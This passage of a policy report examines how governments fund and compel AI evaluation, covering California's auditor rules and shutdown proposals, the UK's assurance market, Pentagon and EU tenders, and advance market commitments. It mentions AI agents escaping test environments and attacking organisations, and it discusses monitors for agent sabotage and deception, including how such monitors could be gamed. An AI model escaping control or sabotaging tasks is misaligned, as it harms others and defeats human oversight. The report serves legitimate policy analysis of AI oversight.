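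Parents will see only a high-level summary on the operator's website. The state's attorney general gets a fuller summary and can request the report itself for cause, but must keep it confidential. The operator is responsible for both summaries, so it can choose which findings to emphasise, though a company officer must attest that the attorney general's version is accurate.

### The order that could make verification compulsory

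In September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, Newsom moved towards AI safety rules. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that included some of the same measures, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, brought forward the work on auditors.

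| Step | Date in the law | Date under N-9-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the auditor register | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Ban covered audits by unregistered auditors | January 1, 2029 | Unchanged |

The order also asked the Government Operations Agency to report by November 16 on whether four changes to state law would be feasible and effective. The first would require large frontier developers to host IVOs onsite for periodic audits. The second would require independent verification of the safety frameworks and risk assessments these developers already have to file. The third would have an IVO regularly check that each frontier model has a working "kill switch". The fourth would require developers to report more incidents in which they lose control of an AI system.

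The central proposal of the agency's report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", is that the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. That would be a large change from the summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring system, when METR and Redwood Research could publish only a broad summary.

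The state could also order a developer to halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The state's own purchases might complicate such an order. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which would investigate after each shutdown, already uses Claude to help find and patch weaknesses in state software. If officials had to shut down Claude, they would lose that help in an emergency unless they had kept an alternative ready.

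### Who would choose and pay the verifiers

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers so that developers keep working with them. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the agency's report suggests the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. It would also let the state revoke the licence of a verifier that lacks independence or skill.

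Having the state assign verifiers would copy one part of the system that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful, but it might achieve less without that system's central payment and back-checks.

The report also recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, which would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. This could work against the aim of better audits by discouraging extra testing. With a 10 percent surcharge, a developer that wanted $1 million of testing beyond the legal minimum would pay $1.1 million. A levy based on a developer's revenue or computing power could raise the same money without making careful testing more expensive.

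Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said he was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation, which fits the company's June proposal that governments require outside evaluators. He didn't endorse state assignment or the surcharge in the statement CalMatters quoted.

Groups that work on AI safety were more enthusiastic. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on frontier AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special legislative session or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns.

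The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. CalMatters doesn't quote him making the same promise about compulsory verification, the part that would give IVOs paying clients.

If the legislature requires verification, California is less likely than the Pentagon to run out of assessors, because it would have a handful of frontier developers to cover instead of 80,000 contractors. Assessing five developers with teams the size of METR's at Anthropic would take 30 people. It would be hard to find 30 who understand frontier models, have no conflicts of interest and don't already work for one of the developers.

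## Governments as buyers of evaluations and safety research

A government that wants an AI system tested can pay for the work by hiring its own testers, ordering software from a company, giving grants to researchers, or promising to buy a tool that nobody has built yet. Paying directly lets a government test models it will never use and share the results with everyone, which contract conditions such as GSA's do not.

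The United Kingdom is a useful example because it runs a public testing institute and is also trying to grow a private market.

### What the AI Security Institute buys and gives away

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests leading models before release, researches safeguards and has committed more than £15 million to grants. DSIT budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the following four years. The four-year total of £240 million is 12 percent of the £2 billion that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

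Anthropic's pledge to invest in evaluation capacity averages at least $200 million a year, about two and a half times AISI's budget. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so its pre-release testing depends on developers' cooperation.

One of its grant programmes, the £5 million Challenge Fund, offered up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. That is enough for at least 25 projects. Grants suit open questions, such as how people can keep control of autonomous systems, because nobody can describe a good answer in advance. However, a project that finds nothing costs the funder as much as one that succeeds.

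AISI also gives away Inspect, a program for running evaluations that it released in May 2024 under the permissive MIT licence. A tester supplies a dataset of problems, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them (for instance, by letting it run code), and a "scorer" that marks the results. The parts are separate, so the tester can try a new model or a stricter scorer without rewriting the rest. METR later replaced its own platform, Vivaria, with Inspect, and Apollo Research also adopted it.

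### How the UK measured its assurance market

The British government commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to do the study that estimated AI assurance adds £1.01 billion to the country's economy. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site, lists a £159,725 contract with the firm for AI assurance research from November 2023 to March 2024. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) presented the findings in November 2024.

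The £1.01 billion is gross value added (GVA), the value of what companies produce minus what they spend on other companies' goods and services. It is roughly their wages plus profits, so it doesn't measure how much customers paid.

The total covers 524 companies in four groups:

| Group | Companies | Estimated GVA |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | £0.36 billion |
| AI developers | 225 | £0.65 billion for these three groups together |
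| Diversified firms, which also sell other things | 182 | |
| In-house adopters | 33 | |

Together, the specialists and the AI developers employ 96 percent of AI assurance workers. If workers in each group produce about the same value, developers account for roughly £0.6 billion, well over half the total. A large part of the "assurance market" therefore consists of AI companies supplying checks on AI, rather than independent evaluators.

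The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives £1.01 billion as the GVA of AI assurance in 2024, but the research contract behind the estimate ended in March of that year, so the figure may describe 2023. The whole AI sector's GVA rose from £5.8 billion in 2023 to £11.8 billion in 2024, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. Assurance was therefore about 17 percent of the sector if the estimate describes 2023, but only 9 percent if it describes 2024.

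Frontier Economics projected that the assurance market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years, even if many barriers remained. The roadmap gives a higher figure of £18.8 billion, which assumes that Britain removes the barriers to widespread use of AI. Reaching the lower figure from £1.01 billion in 2024 would require growth of about 18 percent a year, and reaching the higher one would require about 30 percent.

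Growth to £6.53 billion wouldn't show that the government's policies had worked, because the market was projected to reach that size without most of them. The higher projection depends on how much AI British organisations use, and more use doesn't necessarily mean better checks.

The British estimate is also hard to reconcile with a worldwide one. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024), in *Assuring growth*, cite a forecast by Juniper Ventures that the global market for assurance technology would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. Together, the two estimates would give Britain about four-fifths of the world market at the start of that period, so they almost certainly count different things. The Juniper forecast also implies that the market would more than double every year for seven years.

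### What holds the British market back

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* identifies four barriers: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure. Information asymmetries produce the lemons problem, and positive externalities are benefits to outsiders that a buyer has no reason to pay for.

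Many potential customers also don't know what is available to buy. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders conducted for DSIT, 98 percent were familiar with risk assessments but only 35 percent with red-teaming, and 44 percent felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British rules.

DSIT found that most users of assurance buy it to protect their reputation, which gives them little reason to test for harms that nobody would trace back to them. The public doesn't send a clear signal either. People in focus groups looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand or certification mark, and worried about a limited range of risks.

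Frontier Economics estimated the gap between suppliers' current sales and what customers might spend at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, which is too wide a range to be much help to a company deciding whether to hire 20 testers.

The roadmap's own list of barriers covers quality, skills, access to information and innovation. These are mostly problems with supplying assurance, and the list no longer includes externalities. The roadmap describes market incentives to invest in new assurance methods as weak and announces an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. Frontier Economics had also suggested incentives for companies to use assurance, but none of the roadmap's main actions pays or requires companies to buy it.

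### Progress since the roadmap

Nine months after the roadmap, DSIT launched a consortium to develop an assurance profession. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs the consortium, and techUK, a trade association, leads its industry group. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium's first-year tasks are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information assurers need from clients. By September 2026, work on all three was under way.

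The National Physical Laboratory has also opened a Centre for AI Measurement, which is supposed to make test results easier to compare and bring assurance tools to market faster. UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for organisations that certify AI management systems. Such a certificate covers how a company manages its AI, so it may reveal little about what a particular model does.

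Funding has been slower to arrive. The Innovation Fund was due to open for applications in spring 2026, but techUK's *One year on*, the programme for a late-September meeting, still included the question of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

A voluntary code could help careful assurers stand out, provided customers can find out who breaks it, but it won't create customers. The fund is worth about 1 percent of the market's estimated GVA, too little to replace missing demand, but it could pay for methods that everyone can use. An earlier programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI for bias, and their solutions are now public.

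### When public bodies test for themselves

A public body that needs an evaluation can buy it or do the work in-house. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 officials and suppliers about this choice for *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*.

Intelligence agencies started using AI early, when there was almost no outside market for testing, so they built their own testing teams. They still do most of their testing themselves and buy outside tools only for specialised tasks. The armed forces have fewer technical staff, and several interviewees called outside suppliers "critical" to them. Police forces outsourced tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company.

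The interviews suggest that early public investment can have a lasting effect on private demand. An agency that has trained its own testers will compare an outside offer with staff who are already on its payroll and have security clearance.

Even willing buyers are hard to sell to. Karner and colleagues list slow procurement, lack of funding and difficulties with sharing information among the obstacles. Police buyers often can't describe a sensitive need to the whole market, so they go back to the same few vetted companies, and a new evaluator with a better test may never learn of the need.

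One interviewee described a compromise in which the government sets the criteria, contractors test against them, and the government validates the results. Validation would include something like Gujarat's back-checks, and it would let officials buy a lot of testing without accepting all the results unchecked.

### The Pentagon's Mystic Depot

On March 11, 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a system to test AI, under the name Mystic Depot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes its two parts. The first is a set of benchmarks for government work, including work classified as secret or top secret. The second is an evaluation harness, software that connects to a model, gives it tasks, scores the results and reports them.

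The harness has to work with any vendor's system and test new models as they come out. It should run automated red-teaming and simulate the patchy networks soldiers may have to use. According to ExecutiveGov, the benchmarks should break a mission into measurable tasks, set clear scoring rules, use open models as a baseline and resist gaming.

The buyers also want to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) quotes the notice's question of whether "human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes". Suppose analysts spot 80 of 100 threats and a model spots 85, but analysts who use the model stop looking carefully and spot only 78 with it. Buyers who tested only the model would have reason to buy it, even though their analysts would spot fewer threats with it.

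CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* identifies a lack of proper evaluation as the core problem in the department's rapid adoption of AI. The Pentagon had already paid for work on this problem, which Freeman, Adams and colleagues (2024) reported to its operational testing office 18 months earlier in *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness*.

DefenseScoop's report on Mystic Depot gave no price. Companies had 13 days to respond, which favoured those that already had a product. The specification is unusually detailed for an AI evaluation, but it mostly describes what the buyer needs for its own missions. A hospital can't use a top secret benchmark, though it might benefit from the harness if the contractor can sell a civilian version.

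### The EU's tender for model evaluations

In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, invited bids to develop tests for dangers AI poses to the public. It offered contracts worth €9.08 million in six lots. Five lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider harm to society. The work includes modelling how each harm could happen and building tests for it. The sixth lot is for software to evaluate AI agents.

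The tender's budget averages about €1.5 million per lot, and AISI spends as much as the whole tender in under two months. But the AI Office has legal powers that AISI lacks. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. These powers may make even a modest evaluation more useful than an excellent one that depends on the developer's consent.

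### How the pneumococcal vaccine commitment worked

With AISI's grants and the two tenders, the buyer chooses a supplier before the work is done. With an advance market commitment, the buyer promises to pay for any supplier's product, but only if it works and people use it. The best-known example is for a vaccine against pneumococcal bacteria, which cause pneumonia and meningitis and once killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year.

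A vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, but it was too expensive for poor countries and did not cover some strains common there. In 2007 five governments (Italy, the UK, Canada, Russia and Norway) and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to a scheme that opened in 2009 through Gavi, the international vaccine alliance.

To qualify, a vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60 percent of serious pneumococcal disease in the target region, including three named types, and pass the World Health Organization's quality review. Manufacturers promised to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each, which Gavi and the receiving countries paid. Donors added another $3.50 per dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses.

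Each manufacturer got a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to how much of the annual target of 200 million doses it promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year got 15 percent, or $225 million. If it sold all 300 million doses over ten years at the maximum price, it would earn $1.275 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose.

The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report that by 2020, three vaccines had qualified for the scheme and more than 150 million children had received one. They cite an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways also count the scheme as a success for joint public and private funding.

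Observers disagree about how much of this the commitment caused. GSK and Pfizer, the first two suppliers, were already far along in developing their vaccines when donors made the commitment, and both could expect large sales in rich countries. Critics, including Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that the scheme overpaid companies for vaccines they would have made anyway and that tougher bargaining could have secured more doses.

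Defenders reply that the aim was to get companies to build enough factory capacity for poor countries, and to build it sooner. Kremer and colleagues point out that the pneumococcal vaccine spread through Gavi's countries faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This suggests that the commitment sped up the rollout, though comparing two vaccines can't rule out other causes. The third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, is more likely to have been drawn in by the promise of a market, but it also had grant-funded help with development.

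The case for commitments is therefore much stronger when they are used to get a nearly finished product made in quantity than to get a new one invented. The catalytic converter was similarly close to finished when the Clean Air Act forced carmakers to install it in American cars.

### What a commitment for AI safety tools would have to specify

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed in 2024 that the UK spend an initial £50 million on "pull mechanisms", which pay only for results, such as advance market commitments, prizes and milestone payments. They note that NASA's $2 million lunar lander prize led to $20 million of investment. Under an advance market commitment, the funder pays for each unit that customers use instead of paying once for an invention, as with a prize, so the developer also has to make something people want.

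A hypothetical commitment for a tool that monitors AI agents shows which terms a government would have to settle:

| Term | Pneumococcal vaccine | Monitor for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Covers set strains and passes quality review | Catches 95 percent of planted sabotage and flags at most 1 percent of normal tasks |
| Who decides | World Health Organization and an independent committee | A public laboratory with secret test cases |
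| Who uses it | Countries that apply and pay part of the price | Companies that run agents and pay the basic price |
| Top-up | $3.50 a dose for about the first fifth of doses | £4,000 per customer for the first 10,000 customers |
| Maximum basic price | $3.50 a dose | £1,000 per customer |

Suppose the monitor costs £25 million to develop, has a 50% chance of working, and costs almost nothing to copy. Without help, success would bring in £10 million from 10,000 customers paying £1,000 each, so a company won't try. With the top-up, success brings in £50 million, and a 50% chance of that is worth £25 million, so the company just breaks even. The government pays nothing if the tool fails. If it works, the government pays £40 million for this one tool, which is most of the £50 million that Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed.

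Suppose the government promises to pay for a tool that "reliably detects deceptive AI" but doesn't specify a test. The company has to spend its £25 million first and then persuade officials that the tool qualifies. If it thinks they would reject a working monitor half the time, the pledge has to double to £80 million to make the attempt worthwhile. Officials who feel pressure to announce a success could also accept a tool that doesn't work.

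Setting a numerical target doesn't fully solve this problem, because the number may measure the wrong thing. A company could train its monitor to spot planted sabotage, which tends to look staged, and still miss real sabotage. Nobody can count the deceptions a monitor missed if the agents were never caught, whereas doctors can count how many vaccinated children fall ill.

A commitment makes more sense for tools that can be tested by trying to break them. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) recommends commitments where clear technical milestones are achievable, such as for secure computing environments for large AI training runs. A government could test one by hiring skilled hackers to attack it for a fixed number of hours. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways suggest a £10 million prize for methods that let a developer prove a fact about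 its model, such as that its training data contained no sensitive information, without revealing the data. A judge could test such a method by trying to make it accept a false claim. For more basic research, Kraprayoon recommends fast grants.

The vaccine scheme could also keep much the same specification for ten years. An AI monitor that passes the test this year may fail against next year's models, so the contract would need to require regular retests. It would also have to limit how much harder the test can get, or companies would fear that the government could raise the standard after they had spent their money.

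### Whether free public tools drive out private sellers

Companies that sell evaluations can object that they have to compete with a taxpayer-funded institute. If AISI tests a model for free before release, the developer has less reason to pay a private evaluator for a similar test. Investors may then avoid companies whose best product the government could start giving away.

The objection that public funding crowds out private work is weaker for shared software and open benchmarks. If 20 evaluators each spend £500,000 on similar programs to run their tests, they spend £10 million in total. One public program that costs £2 million would save the other £8 million and let small companies enter the market without building their own. There is a good case for funding such a program publicly because it is close to a public good. METR's decision to retire Vivaria is a kind of crowding out, but it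 freed METR's engineers to work on tests.

Inspect is free, but its MIT licence allows companies to sell a paid version, as Promptfoo does with its own free tool.

Free advice may do more harm to small assurance providers. DSIT has been developing AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment of how companies manage AI. Its 2024 report cites a study which found that smaller providers tend to sell hands-off governance audits, which are probably the easiest service to replace with a free questionnaire. DSIT expects its free resources to increase demand by teaching companies what assurance is. It could find out which effect is larger by asking companies that complete the questionnaire whether they later hired an assurance provider.

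Public testers also compete with private ones for staff. The roadmap reports that assurance firms, especially smaller ones, struggle to hire and keep people with the right skills. More grants and tenders won't help much in the short run if they only raise the salaries of the same few people, so part of the money would have to go to training more people.

Secret tests are a harder case because sharing them can destroy their value. A public laboratory could publish the software and sample questions, keep the actual test questions secret, and pay several outside evaluators to write and run new tests. Private sellers would then have a steady customer, and the laboratory could compare the evaluators' results to see which did careful work.
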